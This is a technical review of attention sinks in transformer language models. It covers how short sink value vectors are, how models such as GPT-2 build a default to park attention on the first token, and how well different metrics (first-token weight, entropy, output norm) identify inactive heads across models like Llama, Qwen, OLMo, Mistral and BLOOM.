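A real head can write both a bias, $a\,v_s$, and a leak, $(1-a)\,r$, and comparing their lengths shows which contributes more to the output. For the output of one head, the no-op and implicit-bias accounts of sinks are the same formula with different lengths of $v_s$, though the survey by Su and colleagues treats them as separate theories.

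### How short the sink value must be

If a head puts a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ on the sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, the bound of Fesser and colleagues introduced earlier limits the length of the sink value to $(\delta + \epsilon V_{\max})/(1-\epsilon)$. This limit loosens quickly as the weight falls. If an output counts as negligible when it is at most 2% as long as the longest value, the sink value can be at most 3% as long as the longest value at a sink weight of 0.99, 13% at 0.9, and 46% at 0.7. At 0.51 the limit reaches 100%, which every value satisfies. The bound is therefore informative for heads that park firmly on the sink, but not for a head with a sink weight of 0.3, the usual threshold for the sink rate.

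It also runs in one direction only, from a negligible output to a short sink value. For the reverse one needs

$$\lVert o \rVert \le a\,\lVert v_s \rVert + (1-a)\,V_{\max},$$

which is small only if the sink value is short and the weight on other tokens is small as well. A short value at position 0 does not make a head silent at a token where it gives that position half its attention.

When either inequality is applied to measurements, the values must include $W_O$, because $W_O$ may shrink a vector that is long inside the head. Published ratios usually compare the sink with the average value, whereas $V_{\max}$ is the longest value.

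### How short sink values are in trained models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives an early measurement that does include $W_O$. In a retrained GPT-2 medium, it compares the vector a head would write if it attended only to BOS with the vectors it would write for other tokens. In the median head, the BOS vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head puts 0.95 of its attention on BOS, BOS contributes about 0.05 of a typical vector's length, and the other tokens together contribute at most about the same if their vectors are of typical length. The constant from BOS and the leak from other tokens may therefore be equally large, and the output is at most about a tenth of the typical length.

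Fu and colleagues likewise found that in several larger models with ordinary softmax attention, the length of the first token's value was close to zero compared with that of later tokens' values. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also have such sinks. In a large vision transformer, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks whose values were less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, and another whose values had ordinary lengths.

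The first token's value kept its ordinary length in models that gave heads somewhere else to park, which suggests that parking makes it short, rather than something else unusual about the first position. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compared models that differed only in their attention mechanism. In the standard models, the value at position 0 was 0.42 times as long as values from position 4 onwards with 124 million parameters, and 0.36 times as long with 350 million. Other models had a sink logit, a learned term in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention and contributes nothing to the output. Their ratios were 0.99 and 1.01, and position 0 received less than 1% of the attention.

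Another variant multiplied each value by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The first token still received 7.1% of all attention, slightly more than the 6.0% in the standard model, but its value had an ordinary length before the multiplication, because the factor suppressed it afterwards. Values therefore seem to shrink when a token receives a lot of attention and nothing else suppresses its contribution.

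The ratios of 0.42 and 0.36 are well above Gurnee and colleagues' figure of one nineteenth, but they are averages over all heads, including those that rarely attend to position 0, and they leave out $W_O$. In these small models, position 0 received only 6% and 11% of attention overall. The ratios show that the shrinkage exists but give little indication of how small a parked head's output is.

Setting the first token's value to zero tests more directly whether a parked head writes anything. Fu and colleagues did this in the key-value cache of two Qwen3 models and ran nine benchmarks. When they zeroed the value only in heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.75, the mean score went from 70.36 to 70.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.91 to 67.09 for Qwen3-14B. In these heads, the first token's value had no effect that the benchmarks could detect, either as content or as a useful bias.

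Setting the first token's value to zero in every head, however, lowered the mean score of Qwen3-8B to 64.10 and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.42 to 50.27. The 14B model lost only about one point on average. Fu and colleagues call the drop negligible, which fits the 14B model but hardly the 8B one. So some heads below the threshold in Qwen3-8B write something useful when they attend to the first token. This could be a fixed vector or information about the token itself, and setting the value to zero does not show which.

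Swapping values between inputs can show whether a sink adds the same thing for every input, and Fesser and colleagues did this in vision transformers. For sinks with short values, it made little difference whether they set the value to zero or replaced it with the sink value from another image. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value was much more disruptive, as one would expect if the head relied on the value being small. For sinks with longer values, setting the value to zero changed the model's final representations substantially, but a sink value from another image did much less damage than an ordinary token's value. Most of what these sinks added was the same for every image, which makes them a bias in the sense above. The tests on the Qwen models did not include a comparable swap.

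### Whether the output is the same across prompts

The idea that sinks supply a bias goes back to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which argued that massive activations draw attention to their tokens and so add implicit, input-independent bias terms to the attention output. In Llama-2-13B, where massive activations occur only at the first token, the largest had a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6 over 100 texts. The replacement test described earlier for Llama-2-7B had the same outcome in this model. Replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm, while replacing them with zeros ruined the model's predictions. But zeroing a massive activation also changes the sink's key, and heads that had been parked then spread their attention over the text, so the test does not show that the constant matters as a bias in the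 output.

Measuring what the heads write avoids this problem. Ruscio and colleagues ran 64 Wikipedia passages through three models and recorded each head's output at position 64, after applying $W_O$. They used cosine similarity to measure how consistent the output's direction was across passages, and ranked the heads by the average attention weight they gave to position 0 from position 64.

| Model | Consistency, top tenth of heads | Consistency, bottom tenth | Rank correlation over all heads |
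|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

In Llama and Mistral, heads that attend most to BOS write much more similar vectors across passages than heads that attend to it least. The output formula predicts this, because a larger $a$ gives more weight to a vector that cannot vary.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how large the constant part is. Suppose the output consists of a fixed vector of length $F$ and a varying part of length $V$, and that the varying parts from different passages are at right angles to each other and to the fixed vector. The cosine similarity between two outputs is then

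$$\frac{F^2}{F^2 + V^2}.$$

A similarity of 0.66 corresponds to a fixed part about 1.4 times as long as the varying part, and 0.49 to two parts of nearly equal length. So even among the heads that attend most to BOS, a good deal of the output's direction depends on the text. For the bottom tenth in Llama, at 0.14, the fixed part is about 0.4 times as long as the varying part. These ratios are only illustrative, because the reported figures average over many heads, and $r$ may have a constant component that would count towards $F$.

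Cosine similarity ignores length, so it is a poor test of whether a head writes almost nothing. A head with a sink value of exactly zero writes only $(1-a)\,r$, and the direction of $r$ changes with the text, so the head would have low consistency even though it adds almost nothing. Conversely, a very short sink value produces high consistency if the leak is shorter still. The result for Llama is therefore compatible with Fu and colleagues' finding in Qwen3 that the sink value can be set to zero in strongly parked heads without loss, because a fixed vector can dominate the direction of an output that is too small to matter.

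Qwen-2.5-3B shows no such gap, and the top tenth of heads is even slightly less consistent than the bottom tenth. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the top tenth's lower consistency to the missing BOS token. Each passage begins with a different token, and the value at position 0 depends slightly on that token, as the two layer 5 heads described earlier showed. The bottom tenth's high consistency needs another explanation, possibly the learned bias vector that Qwen-2.5 adds to every value. Because attention weights sum to one, that vector enters each head's output in full whatever the head attends to, which would raise the consistency of heads that never park.

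Within one text, every query that parks at position 0 in a given Qwen head receives the same value, so the head writes nearly the same vector at all those tokens. Because Qwen has no BOS token, the head can write a different vector in a text that begins differently. In Llama and Mistral, the vector stays nearly the same across texts too, because every text begins with BOS.

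## What makes a head park or read

A head parks at a token when the sink's score is well above the combined score of all the other visible tokens, which is the quantity $L$ in the gate formula. The head can therefore start reading when another key matches the query unusually well, which raises $L$, or when the query aligns less with the constant key, which lowers the sink's score. In heads that park most of the time, the sink's score is higher than $L$ for nearly every query, so they park by default and read only when one of these changes occurs.

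### Why most queries favour the sink

The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Gu and colleagues measured these factors separately in Llama-3-8B. The first token's key is much shorter than the others, which on its own would give it a low score. But its cosine with the queries of later tokens is so much larger that it still gets the highest score. As an invented example, a key half as long as the others with a cosine of 0.8 scores four times as high as a full-length key with a cosine of 0.1.

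If nearly all queries lie at a small angle to one fixed vector, they must have a component in common. Write each query as $q_i = \bar q + d_i$, where $\bar q$ is the head's average query and $d_i$ is the deviation at token $i$. The sink's score is then

$$z_s = \frac{\bar q \cdot k_0 + d_i \cdot k_0}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

The term $\bar q \cdot k_0$ is the same for every token of every text and is the head's default. A token can strengthen or weaken that default only through $d_i \cdot k_0$.

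Heads park by default even on meaningless input. When Gu and colleagues fed models random tokens, the sink rate fell only from 99.0% to 91.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 92.5% to 90.1% in Llama-2-7B. It fell further in Mistral-7B, from 97.5% to 75.2%.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* examines attention scores in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Guo and colleagues appended each of 128 random tokens separately to the phrase "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the appended token's scores with the first token and the full stops, which are also sinks in this model, varied far less than its scores with the other words. Whether such heads park or read would therefore depend mostly on the keys of the non-sink tokens. But a random token after one short phrase probably triggers few heads to read, so the experiment is better evidence about parking, the default, than about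 reading.

In models that rotate queries and keys by position, the rotation could spoil the match with a distant first token. *the curious case of the bos token* (Jack Dial, 2025) cites earlier work that attributes the sink's reliability to low-frequency bands, which are pairs of coordinates that turn only slightly from one position to the next. A match that relies on these pairs therefore holds over long distances.

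If heads attend to BOS by default because its key is fixed, making that key vary with the text should weaken the default. *BOS Summary* (2026) gives the BOS token information about the current prompt without changing which tokens the others can attend to. In all five combinations of model and input type, attention shifted from BOS to the prompt tokens, though the size of the shift varied by architecture. The intervention also changes the information that later tokens receive from BOS, and therefore their queries, so it does not isolate the effect of the key.

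### How GPT-2 builds the default

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the default to particular weights in the 124-million-parameter version of that model. GPT-2 differs from the Llama models in two ways that matter here. It adds a learned bias vector $b_Q$ to every query, and it encodes position by adding a learned vector $p_j$ to the embedding of the token at position $j$. Written out with the biases, the dot product of query and key is

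$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot (W_K x_j) + c_i ,$$

where $c_i$ collects the terms that contain the key bias. They are the same for every key $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The middle term, $\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$, does not depend on the query's token at all. It raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every token that can see it.

For $j=0$ this term is large in most heads of the deeper layers. This starts with the first layer's MLP, which turns the position vector $p_0$ into a much larger vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues call $p_j + \mathrm{MLP}_1(p_j)$ the effective positional encoding. At position 0 it has extreme values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. The vector $W_K^\top b_Q$, which determines how strongly each coordinate of $x_j$ contributes to $\Delta_j$, also tends to be largest in these coordinates. The encoding produces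 a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias at position 0 and away from it at the other positions.

GPT-2 therefore has another way to produce a nearly constant key, because $p_0$ is the same whatever token comes first. Its positions also remain distinguishable when every token is the same, which fits a result from Gu and colleagues. On texts made of one repeated token, GPT2-XL, a larger model of the same family, kept a sink rate of 62.3%, while the sinks of the Llama models and Mistral disappeared.

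Ran-Milo and colleagues then intervened on each part of the circuit. They used 300 passages of 40 tokens, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code, and measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token.

| Intervention in GPT-2 | Average weight on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
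| Give the first token the second position's encoding | 0.017 |
| Swap the effective encodings of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw encodings at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keep its position | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove all positional encodings | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

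Attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would give the first token about 0.034 here, so swapping the effective encodings removes its advantage entirely. In the control interventions, erasing the token's identity or swapping the raw encodings after the MLP has run changes almost nothing.

The query bias accounts for only part of the default. Without it, the first token still gets about seven times an even share of attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge secondary contributors that they did not identify. One candidate is the rest of the average query, since $W_Q x_i$ can also have a constant part if the residual stream contains a component shared by every token.

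Such a constant part may also explain how models without query biases form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a constant feature multiplied by $W_Q$ could replace the missing $b_Q$. They cite results from other groups to argue that no single component of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and sinks also form in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without positional encodings. Different architectures must therefore build the default from different parts, which these results do not identify, and an intervention that removes the default in GPT-2 may have no effect in another model.

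### A head that reads after an apostrophe

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which Barbero and colleagues describe as an "if-else" statement, is in the first layer, where each token's residual stream contains only its own embedding. A token's query therefore contains no information about the token before it. If the head responds to a preceding apostrophe, that response must depend on the apostrophe's key.

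Suppose the text contains the word "it's", split into "it", an apostrophe and "s". At "it", no visible key matches the query well, so the head attends to BOS. It writes very little, because BOS has the shortest value vector in this head. At "s", the apostrophe is exactly one position back, and its rotated key gives a score far above that of BOS. Nearly all the attention moves to the apostrophe, which has the longest value vector, so the output jumps. At the next token, the apostrophe is two positions back and its key no longer matches, so the head returns to BOS.

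This switch works by raising $L$, and the sink's score need not change. Barbero and colleagues show the attention pattern and the value lengths, but in this example they don't test what the model loses without the head. They also limit the description to inputs like those seen in training, because attention this sharp eventually disperses as the text grows longer.

The apostrophe head has been called a real-world example of a toy task from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, but its trigger is the token it reads (the key side), while the trigger in the toy task is the current token (the query side). Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which the model has to repeat the preceding character whenever it meets a "t", an "e" or a space. After any other character, the next one follows letter-pair statistics taken from Shakespeare. At the three trigger characters,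 the trained head attends to the preceding character, whatever it is, and everywhere else it attends to BOS. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the attention layer, predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before, but copying became worse than chance.

### Neurons that push a head towards the sink

In later layers the residual stream also holds what earlier MLPs have computed about the text, and that information can shift the query. Gurnee and colleagues looked for single neurons that do this in GPT-2 medium. When a neuron has activation $g$, it adds $g\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output weight vector. The query of a later head changes by $g\,W_Q w_{\text{out}}$, and the dot product of that query with the BOS key changes by $g$ times

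$$h = w_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{BOS}} .$$

Gurnee and colleagues scale each neuron's output weight vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to length one so that neurons are comparable. If $h$ is positive, the neuron is an attention deactivation neuron: activating it should increase the head's attention to BOS and shrink the head's output. If $h$ is negative, activating the neuron should have the opposite effect.

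The score is a heuristic for finding candidates. It leaves out the normalisation before the attention layer and the neuron's effect on other keys. A neuron that raised every key's score equally would have a high $h$ but no effect on attention, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting the neuron's average effect on ordinary keys would correct for this. A neuron's effect also depends on how much weight the sink already has. Adding 2 to the sink's score relative to the rest raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 if the head was already parked.

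Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested candidates by path ablation, which removes one component's contribution from the input of only one other component. They took neuron L4.3594 (neuron 3594 in layer 4), which has the highest score of any neuron in its layer for head L5.H0, the first head in layer 5. They deleted the neuron's contribution to the head's input at randomly chosen tokens in the second half of the context, then compared the head's attention and output with the original run. Where the neuron had been active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of its output, so the neuron had been keeping the head closer to its parked state.

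The ablation shows a causal link between one neuron and one head, and Gurnee and colleagues show five more such pairs. The ablation does not show when the neuron fires, so we don't know under what conditions it affects the head. It also does not show whether the model predicts better because of the neuron.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) applied the same categories to a newer model, OLMo-7B-0424, and found 21 attention deactivation neurons among 352,256. Seventeen of these also belong to another category, neurons that raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary and lower that of the rest. No neuron scored high enough to count as an attention activation neuron.

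The count is weak evidence that MLPs seldom control parking in OLMo, because it depends on a score cutoff and many neurons with small scores can add up to a large push. OLMo's neurons also multiply two projections of their input, so their activations can be strongly negative or strongly positive. In principle, the same neuron could push a head towards the sink on one text and away from it on another.

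### Idle at a token, on a kind of text, or always

Terms such as "dormant", "inactive" and "dead" can refer to three different situations. A head may abstain at some tokens and read at others in the same sentence, as the apostrophe head does. It may park throughout one kind of text and read in another. Or it may never read anything, in which case the model could do without it.

Even heads in circuits that a task depends on can abstain at some tokens. Ye and colleagues found that many of the heads behind the shifted sums described earlier attend to BOS, mostly at positions that play no causal role in the task. Averaged over all positions, such a head would look largely idle, although the model cannot do the task without several of these heads.

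The standard example of a head that parks on a whole kind of text is L16H25 in Llama 2-7B, which reads when the text is code and parks when it comes from Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues described it in 2024. They count from zero, so it is the 26th head in the 17th layer. They showed its attention on three random samples from each source. Zeroing its values made predictions worse on code but had hardly any effect on Wikipedia. They report that many other heads also depend on context, and they chose this one because its condition was easy to describe.

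"Code" and "Wikipedia" are dataset names, though, and nobody has shown that the head responds to whether a text is code. It may respond to a local pattern that is common in code and rare in prose, such as a bracket or an indented line. It would then be the same kind of head as the apostrophe head, with a different trigger. Alternatively, an earlier layer may recognise code and shift the head's query at every token. A Wikipedia article containing a single line of code could distinguish the two explanations, because only a head with a local trigger should read at that line and park everywhere else.

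Gu and colleagues compared 17 domains of the Pile, a large training corpus, and found that the kind of text had a negligible effect on the sink rate across the whole model. Individual heads may still change roles, with some starting to read as others park. The threshold of 0.3 for a head's average weight on the first token also hides many changes. For example, a head whose average falls from 0.9 to 0.4 still counts as having a sink.

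Showing that a head never reads is much harder than showing that it sometimes does, because a head that parks on every text tested may still read on another. Tests on a single benchmark are particularly weak evidence. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok and colleagues (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and compared the effect on MMLU with each head's average attention to BOS. Later work cites the paper as evidence that heads with high BOS attention can be removed with negligible loss of performance. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and these heads may read on other kinds of text. Testing the Llama 2 head only on Wikipedia would have made it seem removable too, although it reads elsewhere.

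### The collapsed heads of BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, makes the most explicit case that some heads have stopped working. The paper reports that between 31% and 44% of heads have collapsed onto the first token in four sizes of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models released in 2022. Schallon argues that these heads can be made useful by resetting and retraining them, which gives the model capacity it never had access to.

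The classification is based on each head's average attention to position 0. A head counts as healthy up to 0.50, as a "BOS-sink" from 0.50 to 0.95, and as "dead" above 0.95. Of the 384 heads in BLOOM-1b7, 242 were healthy, 136 were BOS-sinks, three were dead, and three had unusually concentrated attention of another kind. So fewer than 1% of heads come close to never reading. Each BOS-sink gave, on average, between 5% and 50% of its attention to other tokens, as one would expect of heads that park at most tokens and read at some.

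The three dead heads had zero entropy, which means they put all their attention on one position at every token. But Schallon measured this on a single diagnostic prompt, and states that the results are stable across prompts without giving figures for others. The Llama 2 head might well have looked the same on one Wikipedia passage.

Schallon also describes the averages as strongly bimodal, with heads near 0 or above 0.8 and very few between, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Some of the paper's other figures do not fit this well. A later experiment used the 18 heads with index 5 in layers 5 to 22, and all of them had averages between 0.166 and 0.666. One head at 0.483 counted as healthy, and another at 0.507 counted as collapsed.

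The proposed cause is ALiBi, the method BLOOM uses to represent position. ALiBi subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a fixed slope for each head. In BLOOM-1b7 the collapsed heads are mostly those with indices 9 to 15. Schallon writes that these have the steepest slopes, but the paper's appendix lists them as the shallowest. The slope is 0.707 in head 0 and 0.0039 in head 15, so the penalty for a key 100 positions back is 70.7 in head 0 and 0.39 in head 15.

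The corrected slopes suggest a different explanation. For late tokens, the first token is the most distant key and receives the largest penalty. A head with a steep slope can hardly park there, because no ordinary score would offset a penalty of 70, but a head with a shallow slope can. The heads with high attention to position 0 would then be those with slopes shallow enough to park there, and their position in the index does not indicate whether they are defective.

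The repair is also weak evidence that the heads were broken. Schallon gave the collapsed heads new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero, and trained only these heads. Afterwards, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy. But a head counts as healthy if its average attention to position 0 is at most 0.50, and random weights remove the alignment between queries and the first key before training begins. Resetting the 14 heads with index 5 that were already healthy also substantially lowered their attention to position 0.

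The training was also too short to show whether the heads would park again. In a control run on ordinary web text, all the targeted heads had recovered after three passes through about 541,000 tokens (1.6 million in total). In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, the sink appeared only after one to two billion tokens.

Better predictions would be stronger evidence, but the results are mixed. After both rounds of repair on a specially chosen corpus, perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve held-out prompts. The model repaired on web text improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on other web text and got worse on the twelve prompts. Schallon attributes this to specialisation, which is plausible, since any model improves on the kind of text it has just trained on. But then the gains don't support the repair, because ordinary fine-tuning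 of the same weights might have produced them too. Schallon did train the collapsed heads without resetting them and reports that none recovered in 15 epochs, but gives no perplexity for that run. The full repair was done on only one model, and the extended version was run once. It shows that heads which used to park can be made to attend elsewhere, but not whether they had ever been unable to read.

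## Telling parking from selective attention in recorded activations

Schallon sorted BLOOM's heads using only each head's average attention weight on the first token. A full recording of a model's activations also includes every head's weights, values and output at every token. Researchers mostly use five measures: the attention weight on the first token, the entropy of the weights, the length of the sink token's value vector, the length of the head's output, and the similarity of its outputs across prompts. These measures depend on different parts of the computation, so a head can seem parked on one and selective on another.

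### Three heads with identical weights

Suppose that heads A, B and C each give the first key a weight of 0.97 on two prompts, and give the remaining 0.03 to a content token whose value has length one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let values have only two coordinates, and let the content value be (0, 1) on the first prompt and (0, −1) on the second. The heads differ only in their sink values:

- Head A has a sink value of (0.05, 0) on both prompts.
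- Head B has (1, 0) on both.
- Head C has (1, 0) on the first prompt and (0, 1) on the second, as could happen in a model without BOS, where the first token changes from text to text.

Each output is 0.97 times the sink value plus 0.03 times the content value.

| Head | Weight on first key | Output, prompt 1 | Output, prompt 2 | Output lengths | Cosine between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | (0.0485, 0.03) | (0.0485, −0.03) | 0.057 and 0.057 | 0.45 |
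| B | 0.97 | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.97, −0.03) | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.97 | (0.97, 0.03) | (0, 0.94) | 0.97 and 0.94 | 0.03 |

The first-token weight is the same for all three heads, and so is the entropy. For a query at position $i$, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij},$$

which is zero when one key has all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ keys share it evenly. Here it is 0.13 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A head that gives 0.97 to the preceding token also has an entropy of 0.13, although it is reading. Low entropy shows that attention is concentrated, but not on what.

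Output length distinguishes A, which adds almost nothing, but B and C have outputs of similar length. B and C differ in the cosine between their outputs on the two prompts. B adds nearly the same vector both times, so it abstains in the sense defined earlier, while C's output depends on the prompt.

The cosine ignores length, so it is only useful once we know that the output is long enough to matter. A's cosine is 0.45 because the constant part of its output is so short that a leak of 0.03 can change the output's direction. The value therefore doesn't show that A passes on varying content.

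The comparison also has to be between prompts, because within a single prompt C looks just like B.

In this example, the length of the sink value leads to the same conclusion as the output length, but only because all three heads attend so strongly to the sink. The value's length alone does not show whether a head ever uses that value.

### A silent head that does not use the first token

Now add head D, which gives the first key a weight of only 0.05 and spreads the rest over five other tokens, perhaps full stops and line breaks, at 0.19 each. All six values have length 0.05. *One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper on adding a sink token to language models that generate text by diffusion, uses the triangle inequality to bound the output of such a head:

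$$\lVert o \rVert \le \sum_j A_j \lVert v_j \rVert .$$

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that the head then approximates a no-op. D's output has a length of at most 0.05, shorter than A's. But its first-token weight is low and its entropy is 1.73 nats, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six keys, so D looks active by both weight-based measures. Averaging the lengths of all the values in the text would not identify D either, because five tiny values among a thousand barely change the average.

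The right-hand side is only an upper bound, so it can be large while the output is small when long values point in opposing directions and cancel. Measuring the output itself is therefore safer than adding up the lengths of the vectors that sum to it.

### Twelve scores on fourteen models

The broadest comparison of such measures is *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, by Pedro Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. They start with six scores, each with a threshold beyond which a head counts as possibly inactive.

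| Score | Counts as inactive if | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | high | sinks elsewhere; silent heads like D |
| Average entropy of the weights | low | heads that read a single token |
| Length of the first token's value | low | whether the head attends to that value |
| Average length of all values | low | heads that attend to a few tiny values |
| Length of the output at the last token | low | reading at earlier tokens |
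| Average length of the output | low | rare reading; constant vectors like B's |

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gives six more scores. This accounts for raw lengths differing greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can belong to the head with the longest value vectors in the first layer or the head with the shortest in the last layer.

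Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether the heads a score selects are inactive by zeroing them while models answered MMLU questions. They recomputed the scores for every input and zeroed the heads that passed the threshold on that input. They tried seven thresholds per score, chosen to select between 0% and 30% of heads, and compared the results with those from zeroing heads at random. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

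The test measured the largest share of each model's heads that could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. It was repeated on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to.

| Average over 14 models | First-token weight | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% of heads | 12.18% |
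| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

On MMLU, first-token weight missed more than 7% of all heads. Average output length relative to the layer was the best score for 8 of the 14 models, and first-token weight was the best for three (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B).

The averages slightly overstate how well the alternatives perform, because the right-hand column uses the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. But the gap in the OLMo-2 models is too large for this selection to explain. First-token weight identified 0.4% to 2.1% of heads, while the best other score identified 8.3% to 20.6%.

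Much of that gap probably comes from measuring attention at the wrong position. On a sample question, OLMo-2-7B divided its sink attention between two tokens, one of them well into the text. Qwen2.5-7B tended to use the second token as a sink, and Qwen2.5-14B used the first. The scores fit this pattern, since first-token weight found 1.25% of heads in the 7B Qwen model and 11.04% in the 14B model, where no other score did better. The result is stronger evidence against measuring only position 0 than against using attention weights.

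Zeroing also treats heads like B as active. If later layers have come to depend on a constant vector, removing it can do damage even though the vector carries no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average over many texts would test whether the head carries such information, whereas zeroing tests whether it outputs anything at all. Zeroing may put first-token weight at a particular disadvantage, because that measure selects both heads like A and heads like B.

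### Different heads, different thresholds

The scores rarely identify the same heads as inactive. On 100 web texts, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to select about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Except for the layer-relative version of first-token weight, every other score shared less than 19% of its selection with first-token weight, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

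The quietest heads may still attend heavily to the sink. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in this model give the first token an average weight above 0.8. If the quietest tenth were a random draw from that group, only about 22% of them would also be in the top tenth by first-token weight. Among heads that park heavily, small differences in weight may have little to do with how much they write.

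Thresholds based on attention weights also transfer badly between datasets. Selecting 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a first-token weight threshold of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. At 0.077, a head can count as inactive while over nine tenths of its attention goes to other tokens. The selected heads were also concentrated in different layers, making up more than 60% of layer 23 on MMLU and more than half of layer 3 on PIQA. Thresholds for relative output length varied less, from 0.435 to 0.473, and the share of heads they selected in each layer was stable.

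Text length may account for part of the difference. The MMLU prompts include five worked examples and run to about 3,000 tokens, so many other tokens compete with the first for attention. As three web texts grew longer, the test based on first-token weight selected fewer and fewer heads. The test based on output norm gave noisy results while the texts were short, then settled.

Relative output length can also miss idle heads when most of a layer is idle, because it compares each head only with the layer's average. Suppose that in a layer of 32 heads, 31 write vectors of length 0.05 and one writes a vector of length 1. The average length is 0.08, so each of the 31 idle heads scores 0.63, well above the thresholds just mentioned, and none counts as inactive.

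The exact percentages also call for some caution, because the search was coarse, with only seven thresholds, and some results vary a great deal between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers could zero 1% of heads on MMLU and 31% on PIQA using first-token weight. They tested only single forward passes on multiple-choice questions, and note that in generated text one wrongly zeroed head could spoil everything that follows.

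### When a high first-token weight is informative

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* gives better support for using first-token weight as a sign of parking. Removing any single head with a high average weight on the first token left MMLU accuracy close to its original level in all three models tested. Removing a head with a low weight had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy. However, a useful head could also be removed with little effect, because other heads may do similar work.

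A harder test permanently removed the highest-ranked heads all at once, leaving the first and last layers intact. Removing an eighth of Gemma-3-4B's heads lowered its average score over eight benchmarks only from 0.648 to 0.641, and its MMLU score from 0.597 to 0.594. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads lowered its MMLU score much more, from 0.653 to 0.524.

That study's comparison criteria were two pruning methods based on the size of weights and activations. It did not test output length, so it does not conflict with the finding that output length identifies more idle heads. It also found early layers in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B where the attention weight on the first token was low and removing a head still made little difference. Together, the two studies suggest that a high first-token weight is reasonable evidence that a head is idle, at least in deeper layers and on the tasks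 tested, but that a low weight is poor evidence that it is active.

The result also depends on the test. The pruned Llama model's perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, while a rival method, Wanda-SP, kept it to 10.75. But Wanda-SP left the model with a lower average accuracy, 0.572 against 0.631, so perplexity and accuracy rank the two sets of heads in opposite order.

### A census of Mistral-7B

A head's average weight on the sink is not enough to determine how often it parks fully. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, provides data on this for all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. The data cover 102,400 queries from 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels, with each head's attention sorted by the kind of token it falls on.

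Sinks received 59.8% of all attention, ranging from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2. Oskin counts a head as abstaining at a query when at least 90% of its attention is on sinks. By that criterion, the median head abstained at only 3.8% of queries. A quarter of heads abstained at 0.4% of queries or fewer, and another quarter at 22.6% or more.

These numbers imply that much of the attention on sinks comes from queries where the head is not abstaining. Even if every head in the top quarter abstained at every query, the quartiles would limit the overall abstention rate to 31.7%. Abstaining heads could then account for at most 0.317 of the 0.598, so at least 47% of the weight on sinks comes from queries where the head also gives more than a tenth of its attention to something else, and the sink only reduces what the head reads.

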